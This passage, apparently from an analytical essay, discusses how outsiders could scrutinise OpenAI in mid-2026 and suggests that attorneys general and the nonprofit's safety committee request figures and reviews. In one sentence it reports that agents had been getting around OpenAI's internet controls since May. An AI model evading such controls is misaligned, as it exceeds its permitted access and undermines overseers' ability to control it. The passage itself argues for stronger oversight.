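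In July 2026, an outsider had reason to be moderately concerned and to ask OpenAI more questions. None of the four signs pointed to the agents that had been getting around OpenAI's internet controls since May. Someone authorized to read the company's security alerts would have learned far more from them than from the four signs.

OpenAI could fill most of the gaps with a few figures and a copy of any review it did. The attorneys general and the nonprofit's safety committee are in a good position to ask for them. They would need figures from before and after the move, which will become harder to reconstruct each time OpenAI moves people again.
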